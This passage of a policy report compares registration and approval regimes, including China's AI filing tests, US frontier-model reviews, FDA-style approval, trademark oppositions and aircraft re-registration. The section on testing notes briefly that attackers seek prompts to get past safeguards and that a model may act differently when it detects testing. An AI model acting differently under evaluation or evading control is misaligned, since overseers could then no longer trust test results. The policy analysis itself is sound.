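The provider applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The application includes a form, a report on the provider's security self-assessment, the user agreement, instructions for data labelers, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions. The provincial office reviews the file, tries out the service and passes the case to the national office for a final decision. A company that builds its product on a model someone else has filed goes through a simpler registration with the provincial office.

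A technical standard of February 2024, known as TC260-003, set out the test, and a national standard replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 document requires:

- a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, with acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a random sample of 1,000
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with refusals to at least 95 per cent of a sample of 300
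- at least 500 questions that it should answer, with refusals to no more than 5 per cent of a sample of 300
- a manual check of at least 4,000 items of training data, of which at least 96 per cent must be acceptable

The limit on refusals is sensible, since a model could otherwise pass by refusing everything. The 31 risks fall into five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial offences, violations of people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive services such as medical advice. Chinese officials therefore know what counts as a wrong answer, and much of the examination is censorship.

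The officials' own questions matter because a provider writes its own question bank and can train the model to pass it. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that CAC staff were putting batches of questions to models from large companies and start-ups. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that the company failed the first time without being given a clear reason, asked its competitors what to change, and passed after a process that took months.

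By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted 302 services, and a year later it had accepted more than 600. Although the scheme is called "filing", it works as an approval, because a public service may not launch until the CAC accepts it. It shows that a government can examine hundreds of AI products if it asks narrow questions. It helps much less with frontier models, where the worry is what a model could do for a determined attacker or on its own initiative, and a pass rate of 90 per cent would be useless.

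### Federal review of frontier models in the United States

US officials have tested frontier models by agreement with the developers since 2024. According to The Decoder, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, by the time Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI as partners. The companies also supply versions with weakened safeguards, so testers can see what a model is able to do when it doesn't refuse. Testing the model itself gives better evidence than any written filing.

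The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, set up a more formal process. It told agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom they choose with officials. The benchmark does not cover biological weapons or loss of control.

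Ten days after the order, a favourable government test gave Anthropic little protection. The Commerce Department's testing of its Fable 5 model had found no significant concerns. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported that agencies within the department had approved the model for launch days earlier. But at 1.15 p.m. on a Friday, officials telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an unspecified security concern, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). At 5.21 p.m. they told the company that they were imposing export controls. The controls barred foreign governments, companies and individuals from the models, and Anthropic responded by cutting off all its customers, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

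Lawfare explains that the department can impose a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The department had used such letters to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers at the government's request. According to Tom's Hardware's sources, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had warned Sam Altman not to release it publicly without approval. Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On the day of OpenAI's limited release, the administration approved a limited return for Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model, according to Broadband Breakfast's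 *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026). OpenAI got permission for a general release on 8 July.

Officials finished the voluntary framework in August and kept it secret. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended a meeting to review a draft (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force has told laboratories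 to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The review is still formally voluntary, since the order creates no duty to submit a model and no penalty for refusing. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. The Center is an advocacy group hostile to the administration, and some of its fears, such as party favouritism in choosing trusted partners, are hypothetical. But its main point is hard to dispute, because a company that has watched a rival lose its best products in an afternoon is unlikely to treat an official request as optional.

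Criticism has also come from the president's former AI adviser, David Sacks, who warned that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to cooperate, according to S&P Global, while a Commerce official said he expected more rules on releases.

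The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. It also recommends publishing the criteria for trusted partners. Both changes would help, but neither would address how Anthropic, whose model had passed, was treated. Anthropic had to ask officials what the concern was, whereas a trademark applicant who pays $350 gets written reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal.

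### The dispute over drug-style approval

Some reformers want Congress to replace this improvised system with a law requiring approval before any frontier model goes on sale. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as required experiments plus a government licence that depends on the results. They do not reject this approach, but they conclude that simply copying the FDA would suit AI badly. A drug is a defined substance, whereas a frontier model is one component of many products. AI's harms are also more uncertain than a drug's side effects, because nobody can list them or put probabilities on them. Harm may spread beyond the users who accepted the risk, and responsibility is divided among developers, hosts and application makers.

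*Certified Safe* (2024), which cites Carpenter and Ezell, takes a more favourable view and sets out what an approval scheme would look like. It concedes that the agency would face serious difficulties, and lists measures that governments should pursue before applying approval to frontier models. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that US courts would uphold a scheme modelled on the FAA, the FDA or the nuclear regulator. It proposes that developers make a safety case, a structured argument that a model is acceptably safe, before development begins.

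Much of the disagreement is about endpoints, the outcomes that a trial measures. A cancer trial can measure survival, but no equivalent exists for whether a model would escape human control. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found this problem throughout the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. The framework would require CAISI to evaluate models before release for severe risks, including loss of control and progress towards AI that improves itself. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure either of these, and that even tests for hacking and biological weapons lack a common standard.

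Advocates of approval reply that requiring it would lead companies to develop the tests. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) emphasises how much knowledge about drugs exists only because companies had to produce it before they could sell them. The 1,051 ineffective products are good evidence for this, since nobody tested them properly until a law required it. An approval requirement would also address a weakness in McKernon and colleagues' registry, under which a company that tests little has little to report.

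But researchers had been running controlled trials since the 1940s, so the 1962 law made drug companies use a method that already worked. Testers can already measure whether an AI model finds software vulnerabilities or helps a novice with laboratory work, so a legal requirement could plausibly spread and improve those tests. No method exists for proving that a model will never evade control. If the law required such proof, companies would produce documents that officials had no sound basis for accepting or rejecting.

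Testing before entry also gives less protection against rare harms from AI than from drugs. A model that behaves well in 3,000 tests could still misbehave once in 1,000 uses, and a popular model may handle that many requests in seconds. The 1-in-1,000 bound assumes that the tests resemble real use. But hackers search for prompts that will get past safeguards, whereas patients don't search for harmful doses. A model may also act differently if it detects that it is being tested.

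Qualified examiners are scarce too. OpenAI's plan would let a developer release a model after a deadline even if CAISI had not finished examining it, and CAISI could not block a release in any case. Khan concludes that the check would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up. The FDA's experience with deadlines suggests that an agency short of time may also rush difficult cases. Khan notes that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

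Anthropic (2026) would rely on outside evaluators at first and warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies hire the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that no healthy market of private evaluators exists yet, so government staff should do all the examining at first. Private firms could later work alongside government examiners. Eventually, for each type of risk, the developer would choose one firm and the government would assign another. Officials would always carry out some examinations themselves and would never delegate the decision on whether a company's safety standards were adequate. After the 737 MAX, ARI's plan looks sounder than one in which the developer picks its only examiner,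 because an agency that stops doing examinations soon loses the ability to check them.

The MAX changed during its review, and AI models also change after theirs. A drug's formula stays fixed unless the maker reports a change, and major changes need fresh approval, but a developer may alter a model many times a year. Examiners could not keep up if every update needed approval, but if no updates did, the original approval would soon apply to a version that no longer existed. Agreeing on routine changes in advance, as device makers do, would handle most updates, provided that a large gain in a dangerous ability always triggered a new examination.

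*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each one, and perhaps eventually need permission, as is already required for rocket launches and some biological experiments. Notification requires few examiners and no agreed endpoints, so a government could begin it now and would know which models to test as testing methods improved.

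An agency can be given the power to stop a model before a full approval system exists. One option in Anthropic's framework, which the company published two days before the government took its models offline, would let an agency act only on specified violations, such as a missing risk report or an independent finding of significant catastrophic risk. The agency could not act on its own assessment of the danger, and might have to go through a court. ARI would give senior officials broader emergency powers, but an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting the agency, but both designs would have required the government to state a reason in June 2026, and ARI's would still have allowed it to act the same afternoon.

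## Public opposition and outside challenge

An examiner has little time for each filing and often nothing to compare it with, while a competitor or researcher may know that a claim in it is false. Many registries therefore let outsiders object, either before an entry takes effect or afterwards. Trademark law has the fullest procedure for this, and drug regulation shows how companies use such procedures when they profit from delay.

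### Opposing a trademark

After the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) publishes a mark, opponents have thirty days to file a notice of opposition, though they can ask to extend the deadline to as late as 180 days after publication. The notice states the opponent's grounds and costs $600 for each class of goods. An opponent can rely on any ground on which the examiner could have refused the mark, usually that it resembles the opponent's own.

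The case goes to the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal within the office. The applicant has 40 days to answer. Each side can then demand documents and sworn answers from the other and submit its evidence in writing. Three judges decide the case, and the loser can appeal to a federal court. The procedure resembles a lawsuit and takes about as long. The USPTO's *Fiscal year (FY) 2026* (2026) gives a median of 138 weeks, more than two and a half years, for trial cases decided in the nine months to June 2026. A faster procedure exists, but only three of those cases used it.

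The statute lets "any person who believes that he would be damaged" by a registration oppose it, but the right is narrower than that wording suggests. In 2018 Rebecca Curtin, a law professor and doll collector, opposed a toy company's application to register RAPUNZEL for dolls. She argued that the name of a fairy-tale character cannot identify one maker's dolls, and that registering it would raise prices and discourage other makers. She also submitted a petition with 432 signatures. The board dismissed her case without deciding whether the name could be a trademark.

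The Federal Circuit agreed in *Curtin v. United Trademark Holdings, Inc* (2025), holding that an opponent must have an interest of the kind the statute protects. Curtin's grounds required a commercial interest, such as a competing doll maker's, so a consumer's interest in price and choice did not count. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *米国：重要商標判決紹介（2025年）* (2026), eight years after the office published the mark. The rule keeps out people with no real stake, but it also means that buyers cannot oppose the mark themselves if no rival doll maker thinks an opposition is worth paying for.

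### How oppositions end

Opponents filed 7,650 oppositions in the 2025 fiscal year, 15 per cent more than the year before. There is roughly one opposition for every hundred classes that applicants claim.

Very few trademark oppositions reach a decision on the merits. Katzenberg (2026), in *Zara's Owner Wins on Summary Judgment as TTAB Contested Filings Rise 5.5%*, counted how 1,895 oppositions ended between April and June 2026. Katzenberg runs GleanMark, which sells trademark data, but the count comes from the trademark office's own records.

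| How the opposition ended | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant never answered, so the opponent won by default | 960 | 50.7% |
| Opponent withdrew, or the parties went into settlement | 668 | 35.3% |
| Applicant answered, and the case went to trial, briefing or summary judgment | 22 | 1.2% |
| Other procedural endings | 245 | 12.9% |

The share of defaults rose to 55 per cent in the next quarter, according to GleanMark (2026). Applicants had a reasonable chance when the board decided an opposition on the merits. They won seven of the 21 such decisions between April and June, while opponents won ten outright and four in part.

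An applicant may default because it never had a real business, as with many of the bulk filings that rely on faked specimens, or because it is a small firm with a good case that could not afford a lawyer. The records do not distinguish between these reasons. The filing fee is a minor part of the expense. The office estimates that preparing all the board's paperwork, including appeals, takes about a million hours a year, worth $348 million, according to PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Comments on Standard Trademark Board Paperwork* (2026). That is more than thirty times what the board collects in fees, and the board cannot order a losing opponent to pay the applicant's legal costs.

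Large trademark owners can exploit the opposition process. A company with many marks can have good reason to fight weak cases, because applicants who expect a fight settle sooner. In *The Problem of Earlier Rights*, von Graevenitz, Graham and Myers (2020) found that a subset of firms opposing applications in the EU used their earlier registrations to claim protection well beyond their marks' actual use, which left less room for later applicants. Applicants have tried to raise such conduct before the US trademark board. Mondaq's *Trademark Bullying Is a Poor Defense* describes a small business that accused its opponent of habitually filing weak oppositions, but the accusation did little to help its case.

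The best-known companies account for few of the formal cases, however. Meta, Amazon, Apple, Nike, Google and Disney together filed 28 of the 2,164 oppositions in the quarter that Katzenberg studied. They also filed 62 requests for more time to oppose. Such a request costs little and lets the applicant know that a much richer company is considering a case. Across all companies, about 44 per cent of the quarter's requests had led to an opposition by October. In the other cases, some applicants probably dropped or narrowed their applications under pressure, and some potential opponents probably lost interest. The register does not show how often each happened, so statistics on formal oppositions almost certainly understate the effect of the threat of opposition.

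### Challenging a mark after registration

An outsider who misses the deadline to oppose a trademark can ask the same board to cancel its registration. For the first five years, most of the grounds for opposition remain available. After that, the petitioner must generally show a more serious ground, such as that the owner abandoned the mark, obtained the registration by fraud, or let the mark become the ordinary name of the product.

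Cancellation was too slow and expensive for removing unused marks, so the Trademark Modernization Act of 2020 added two cheaper procedures. In an expungement, the petitioner presents evidence that the owner has never used the mark on some or all of the listed goods. In a re-examination, the petitioner presents evidence that the owner was not yet using the mark on the date it swore that it was. Anyone may file for $400 a class, without showing damage. The office decides whether the evidence is good enough to open a case and then deals with the owner directly, so the petitioner cannot prolong the dispute. The office can also open a case itself. The act also confirmed in statute an even simpler channel, the letter of protest, which lets any outsider send an examiner evidence against a pending application.

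These procedures are accurate. Nearly all the finished cases have removed at least some goods, usually because the owner did not reply. Contested cases have taken about eight months on average. By December 2024 the procedures had cleared more than 25,000 goods and services, according to the USPTO's *Successfully clearing the trademark register using TMA proceedings* (2024). But outsiders filed only about 520 petitions in nearly three years, while the US register holds more than 3.35 million active registrations, according to Leighton's *The Implementation and Effectiveness of Trademark Expungement and Reexamination Proceedings* (2025). One reason for the low number of petitions is that challenging a false entry cost more than filing one, since the cheapest application during that period was $250.

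### Citizen petitions against generic drugs

Since the 1970s anyone has been able to send the FDA a citizen petition asking it to take or refrain from an action. The agency meant petitions as a way for ordinary people to raise concerns, but makers of brand-name drugs also used them to ask the FDA to demand more tests before approving cheaper generic copies. The agency would often hold back approval until its scientists had answered the petition.

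*Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017) notes that delaying generic competition by even a few months can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the brand company. Healthcare Brew's *Citizen petitions can curb generic drug competition, costing billions* (2023) cites a study that found petitions delayed generic versions of the sleeping pill Ambien by 1,225 days, during which the manufacturer, Sanofi, sold $3.1 billion of the drug. Bayer filed a petition one day before its patent on the contraceptive device Mirena expired.

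The FDA denied 92 per cent of the petitions against pending generics that were filed from 2011 to 2015, according to research by Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti cited in *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse*. The figure rose to 98 per cent for petitions filed within six months of the end of the brand's protection. But the FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* shows that the agency fully denied only 69 per cent of those it resolved in the same fiscal years and granted another 25 per cent in part. The two counts would roughly agree if Carrier and Minniti treated most partial grants as denials. A partial grant may only confirm what the agency already planned to do, but some of these petitions probably made a valid point.

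In 2007 Congress barred the FDA from delaying approval of a generic drug because of a petition unless public health required it, and gave the agency 180 days to answer, later cut to 150. It also let the FDA summarily dismiss a petition if its main purpose was delay and it raised no valid issue on its face. The number of petitions still rose. A decade later the FDA had never used its power to dismiss petitions summarily, because it could not prove a company's purpose from the petition, and a long scientific document nearly always looks plausible at first sight.

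In February 2017 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition regulator, sued ViroPharma, which had sent the FDA 24 petitions and 22 other filings about one antibiotic. The courts dismissed the case because the conduct had ended years earlier, and did not rule on whether it was lawful. In draft guidance published in October 2018 and finalised a year later, the FDA said it would name petitions filed mainly to cause delay and refer them to the FTC. It resolved 21 petitions about pending generics and similar drugs in fiscal 2018, but only three in fiscal 2023. That year it approved 841 such drugs and reported no delays.

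The agency thinks the guidance may have helped, and the timing fits, though the FTC's lawsuit could also have frightened companies off. The report of no delays deserves some caution because the FDA doesn't count a petition as causing a delay if it answers within 150 days. The law puts petitions about generics ahead of all others, so the FDA has met that deadline partly by taking staff off other work, including petitions from people worried about a drug's safety.

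### Drug patents that nobody checks

A company applying to sell a new drug must give the FDA a list of patents that cover it. The agency publishes them in a directory, the Orange Book, without checking whether they belong there. A generic maker that wants to sell before a listed patent expires must claim that the patent is invalid or that its copy does not infringe it. If the brand company sues within 45 days, the FDA generally cannot approve the generic for 30 months unless a court rules for the generic maker sooner. The delay begins before any judge has considered the merits of the suit.

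Anyone may dispute an Orange Book listing. The FDA forwards the objection to the company that made the listing, and if the company confirms within thirty days that the entry is correct, the listing stays as it is. According to Citeline's *FDA's Orange Book Dispute Resolution Process May Grow Teeth*, outsiders had used this process more than 60 times in the six years before the FTC began using it.

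From November 2023 to April 2024, the FTC disputed more than 300 patent listings, many of them for parts of inhalers and injector pens. Jeung (2025), in *Antitrust and the Orange Book*, reports that of the first ten companies the FTC wrote to, one withdrew every challenged patent and the others withdrew some or none. Teva defended its listings in a lawsuit against Amneal, which wanted to sell a generic version of a Teva inhaler. A district court ordered Teva to remove five patents (Crowell & Moring, *The FTC Strikes Out*). An appeals court upheld the order in December 2024 because the patents claimed parts of the inhaler but not the drug itself.

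The FTC sent new warning letters in May 2025. By December Teva had asked the FDA to remove more than 200 listings, and the other companies had withdrawn most of theirs. The dispute process was supposed to achieve this, but it took two years, a court ruling and a regulator with the power to sue. Jeung is more doubtful about the benefit, because the studies she reviews find that the number and type of listed patents do not affect when generics arrive. She concludes that improper listings cause unjustified delay only in narrow circumstances. Even so, the episode is strong evidence against letting a registrant rule on objections to its own entry.

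### How outsiders can challenge AI entries now

The EU has made its scientific panel responsible for warning about risks from general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission appointed 60 experts to the panel on 1 June 2026, none of whom may have conflicts of interest with AI companies. By simple majority, they can send a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it belongs in the systemic-risk class but has not been placed there. They must give their reasons and the relevant facts.

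According to Recital 163 of the EU AI Act, alerts from the scientific panel should trigger follow-ups such as investigations, but the operative article says only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The panel also cannot demand evidence. It can ask the Commission to request documents from a developer if a third of its members agree, but the AI Office can refuse.

Members of the public have no formal way to start this process, though they can write to the experts. Article 89 of the AI Act lets companies that build products on a general-purpose model complain that its provider has broken the rules. For finished products, Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act. Once the rules for high-risk uses apply, a tenants' group that found a doubtful exemption in the EU database could complain that the tool does not qualify for it. This is the closest thing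 in AI law to trademark opposition, because there is a published claim to dispute and an official who can overrule it. However, the authority has no deadline and does not have to tell the complainant what it decided.

New York will accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public from January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny, these include the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model, if either results in death or injury. Such a report could work as a challenge after the fact, because officials could compare it with what the developer has published about the same model. But a company's failure to register does not count as an incident, nor does a false statement about who owns the company. A person who spots either can only write to the office or the attorney general, because this article of New York law creates no right for private parties to sue.

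| Route | Who may file | Who decides | Time limit | Effect while pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trademark opposition | People with a suitable interest, usually commercial | Trial board | None | Blocks registration |
| Expungement or re-examination | Anyone | Trademark office | None | Registration stands |
| Citizen petition against a generic | Anyone | FDA | 150 days | Approval goes ahead unless public health requires delay |
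| Dispute over a listed drug patent | Anyone except the company that listed it | The company that listed it | 30 days | Listing stands |
| EU qualified alert | A majority of the scientific panel | Commission | None | Model stays on sale |
| EU complaint about a finished product | Anyone | National authority | None | Product normally stays on sale |
| New York incident report | Anyone | Nobody; no ruling is required | None | None |

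### A dispute over training computation

Suppose a company called Northlight releases a model in Europe and says it activates 60 billion parameters per token and was trained on 2.2 × 10^13 tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × (6 × 10^10) × (2.2 × 10^13), or about 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. A researcher then learns from a data-centre operator that Northlight rented 12,000 chips for thirty days. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and Northlight used 40 per cent of that capacity, the total is about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

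Northlight could answer that it used the chips for this model for only twenty days and for a different project for the other ten. That would give 8.3 × 10^24, close to its original figure. Both accounts fit the public facts, and only the company's computing logs can show which is true.

A trademark opponent would have a published claim to dispute, but the researcher has only Northlight's marketing material, because Northlight is below the threshold by its own count and has filed nothing. She also has no right to file a complaint. She could persuade the scientific panel to act, or find a company that builds on the model and is willing to complain about its supplier.

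If a majority of the panel agreed with her, the case would go to the Commission, the only body that can settle it. The Commission can order Northlight to hand over the logs, fine it for supplying false ones, and put the model in the systemic-risk class. But it has no deadline for deciding whether to ask for the logs. The researcher would have no right to a reply, and might learn the result only if the model appeared on the public list. If it never appeared, she wouldn't know whether the Commission had cleared Northlight or ignored her. In New York, where the same dispute might arise over the threshold of 10^26 operations, she would have no panel to approach and no list of models to check.

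The Commission could remove most of these obstacles with little effort. It could require a short public declaration from any developer whose model comes within, say, a factor of three of the threshold. The declaration would give a range for the computing used, and only officials would see sensitive details. Anyone could then send evidence against it, as in trademark re-examination. The Commission would have a fixed period, perhaps sixty days, to decide whether to open a case, and would publish a sentence or two of reasons. After that the dispute would be between the Commission and the developer. A full trial like the one in a trademark opposition would be too slow, since at 138 weeks it would probably last longer than the model stayed in use.

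An AI registry should also not copy the trademark rule in *Curtin*, which allows only people with a commercial interest to object. A confusingly similar brand name hurts competitors most, so someone with a commercial interest usually has a reason to object. A wrongly classified model could harm people with no commercial interest, and a rule like the one in *Curtin* would prevent them from objecting.

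### What rivals would do with a right to challenge

Rival laboratories would often be the best-informed challengers. They hire each other's staff, rent chips from the same suppliers, and can roughly estimate a model's size from its speed and price. Drug law deliberately encourages rivals to use this kind of knowledge. The first generic maker to challenge a listed patent can win 180 days without competition from other generics, which gives it a strong reason to look for invalid patents.

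The petitions against generics had the same commercial motive, since filing one could delay a competitor whatever the answer. A challenge to an AI entry should therefore never hold up a model's release. If a laboratory could delay a rival's launch for 150 days by filing a scientific-looking document, it would have at least as much reason to do so as Sanofi had. If the model stays on sale while officials review the challenge, a weak challenge gains the challenger little.

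A laboratory might still abuse the process by filing a challenge to learn a rival's secrets, or by announcing one to the press to worry the rival's customers. Officials could limit this by withholding the developer's logs from the challenger, and by keeping the challenge confidential until they decide to open a case. They could also require challengers to disclose who is paying them.

Laboratories may also challenge each other too rarely. There are only about five at the frontier, so each would expect retaliation, and each probably has some borderline classification of its own to protect. Researchers, customers and former employees would then have to supply much of the evidence. Most of them could not afford a challenge as expensive as a trademark case, so their fee should be low or zero.

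Free filing has a drawback because AI has made plausible documents very easy to write. Robertson (2026) reports in *US TTAB is doing more with less, but faces increasing AI hallucinations* that the trademark board is receiving a growing number of filings with invented case citations, while its staff has shrunk slightly. A registry could require a named person to sign each challenge and answer for its truth, as applicants and opponents must in trademark cases. It could let a former employee who files a challenge give their name only to officials.

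## Renewal, correction and removal

A registry entry that was accurate when filed can become wrong when the owner sells the aircraft, the drug goes out of production, or the contact person changes jobs. The person who knows about the change often gains nothing by reporting it. Aircraft, trademark and drug authorities have all found many wrong entries in their records, and all three now require registrants to confirm their entries periodically or lose them.

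### The aircraft register of 2010

Before October 2010, US aircraft registrations had no expiry date. Owners had to report a sale, a change of address or the scrapping of an aircraft, but many did not. According to the FAA's *Re-Registration and Renewal of Aircraft Registration* (2010), about a third of the 357,000 records were questionable. About 17,000 aircraft had been marked "sale reported" for more than six months, meaning the old registration had ended and nobody had completed a new one. Accurate addresses matter because the FAA uses these records to send owners safety notices and to respond when a flight is overdue.

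The FAA had already tried asking owners for updates, and from 1970 to 1978 it required a yearly report from every owner. It then asked for a report only from owners it had not heard from in three years, and the accuracy of names and addresses deteriorated, according to the FAA's *Methodology for the 2012 General Aviation and Part 135 Activity Survey*. Owners who ignored the report risked losing their registration, but many of the revocation orders came back undeliverable. The FAA kept those aircraft on file anyway, because a new owner might still be flying them and it did not want to give the same number to a second aircraft. Eventually the FAA told owners on the form that they need not return it if nothing had changed. After that, it could not tell from a missing reply whether the record was correct or the aircraft no longer existed.

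The 2010 rule removed this ambiguity. It ended every existing registration in stages over three years, and owners who wanted to keep flying had to register again and then renew every three years. The FAA sends reminders about six months and two months before expiry. If the owner does not renew, the agency waits at least 90 days after expiry before cancelling the aircraft's number.

At the end of 2012, with a year of the programme to run, 32,186 of the 352,198 aircraft on file had expired registrations. Three months later, only 2,310 of those had re-registered or updated their status, which suggests that few belonged to active owners who had merely forgotten. *The Effect of Re-Registration*, by the forum user rwanttaja (2013), counted 317,588 aircraft in the FAA's files in November 2013, down from 373,869 at the end of 2010. Over that period 72,888 aircraft, nearly a fifth of the original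 total, left the register, and new registrations replaced some of them. Not all of them left because of the rule, since owners also export and scrap aircraft. Flying's *50,000 U.S. Airplanes Disappear* starts from a lower count, 359,942 in September 2010, and expected a similar fall of about 15 per cent.

Before choosing three years, the FAA had estimated the cost and accuracy of longer terms. The costs below cover 20 years, in 2007 dollars.

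| Renewal term | Cost | Projected share of wrong entries | Wrong entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expiry, with a three-yearly report | $8.4 million | 36.5% | 132,100 |
| 7 years | $7.5 million | 21.7% | 68,900 |
| 5 years | $13.8 million | 12.5% | 37,600 |
| 3 years | $29.9 million | 5.7% | 18,800 |

Renewing every three years instead of every seven would cost about $1.1 million more a year and prevent about 50,000 wrong entries, or roughly $22 a year for each error prevented. That looks like good value for a register that police and safety officials use.

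Congress nonetheless passed a law in 2018 ordering a seven-year term for non-commercial private aircraft. Owners' associations had argued that three years was too onerous for private operators, according to AVweb's *FAA Extends Aircraft Re-Registration Period*. The FAA's *Increase the Duration of Aircraft Registration* (2022) explains that the agency could not apply the change to those aircraft alone, because the same aircraft may make a commercial flight one day and a private one the next. From 23 January 2023 it gave all aircraft a seven-year term, including those with certificates already in force, so on the FAA's schedule none came up for renewal until 2026. If the agency's 2010 forecast was right, the share of wrong entries is now rising towards a fifth. Owners file a short form and pay a $5 fee less often, and they are less likely to miss a deadline and have to ground the aircraft,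 a worry they raised when the FAA first proposed the rule.

The 2022 rule also lets the FAA make an owner file again at any time if it finds that the entry is inaccurate. Previously, the agency could have difficulty getting a known error corrected.

Renewal does little about the ownership fraud described earlier, because an owner who lied in the first filing could repeat the lie. A 2013 audit found that the FAA did not check re-registrations against the original records, according to AIN's *FAA Aviation Registry Lacks Accuracy, Completeness* (2013).

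### Trademark owners asked for proof

A trademark owner files a declaration of use by the sixth year and again at each ten-year renewal. The declaration needs only one specimen for each class, so a photograph of a shirt label would support a class 25 registration covering shoes, shirts, trousers and hats. Special circumstances can excuse a gap in use.

Since November 2017 the trademark office has audited a sample of these declarations, about one in ten according to JD Supra's *Decluttering at the USPTO Via a New Audit Program*. The office asks the owner for proof of use on two more items in each class, and the audit ends if the owner supplies it. If the owner cannot, or deletes an item, the office demands proof for every other item on the registration and removes any that the owner cannot support.

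By September 2025 the USPTO had opened 35,942 audits, according to its *Post registration audit program statistics*. Owners deleted goods, services or whole classes in 47.6 per cent of them, and the office cancelled 5,107 registrations outright, about one in seven. These owners had just sworn that they were using the mark. The 2012 pilot had a similar result, with about half the owners unable to prove use, so the prospect of an audit does not seem to have made declarations much more honest.

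The deletion rate was 43 per cent for registrations whose owners had originally proved use in the United States, and 64 to 67 per cent for those based on a foreign or international registration, which need no initial proof of use. Checking evidence at entry therefore seems to help, though many false claims remain.

The USPTO chose its audits at random until October 2024, when it added audits aimed at suspicious files. It had found applicants using "specimen farms", websites that exist to produce evidence of sales. The USPTO's *Changes in Post-Registration Audit Selection for Affidavits or Declarations of Use* (2024) lists their typical features, such as placeholder text and products that nobody can buy or have shipped to the United States. Targeting should catch more fraud per audit, but it makes later audit figures less representative of the whole register.

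False entries harm other businesses. A company that finds a similar mark on the register may pay for an investigation, start a cancellation case or choose another name, even though nobody uses that mark.

### Dead drugs in the FDA's directory

For decades drug firms had to tell the FDA twice a year about new, altered or discontinued products, but firms with no changes sent no report. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Food and Drug Administration's National Drug Code Directory* (2006) compared the directory with a private database, then asked firms about the differences. In February 2005 the directory listed 123,856 prescription products. An estimated 34,257 of them, or 28 per cent, were no longer on the market or had been listed by mistake, while 9,187 products on sale were missing.

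In just over half the dead entries, the firm had never reported that it had stopped selling the drug. Another 18 per cent arose when firms gave an existing product a new code and left the old one in place, and 13 per cent belonged to firms that had closed. The FDA also made mistakes, and inspectors found the firm's forms in the agency's files for 9 per cent of the missing products. The FDA thought the method exaggerated the problem and pointed out that the share of missing products had fallen since 1990, but the number of dead entries had risen sharply. An earlier study by the same office, published in 1991, had found about 1,400 in a file of some 39,000.

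The FDA had never punished a firm solely for failing to list a drug or update an entry. The private database depended on voluntary reports, but its staff pressed firms for updates, which may be why the inspectors could use it as a benchmark.

In *Drug Listing Inactivations*, an account of the clean-up, FDA official Loebach (2021) explains that the agency had to treat old entries as active because firms were required to report only changes. Some paper entries were more than 20 years old. A firm might list a drug for a single import and never look at the entry again.

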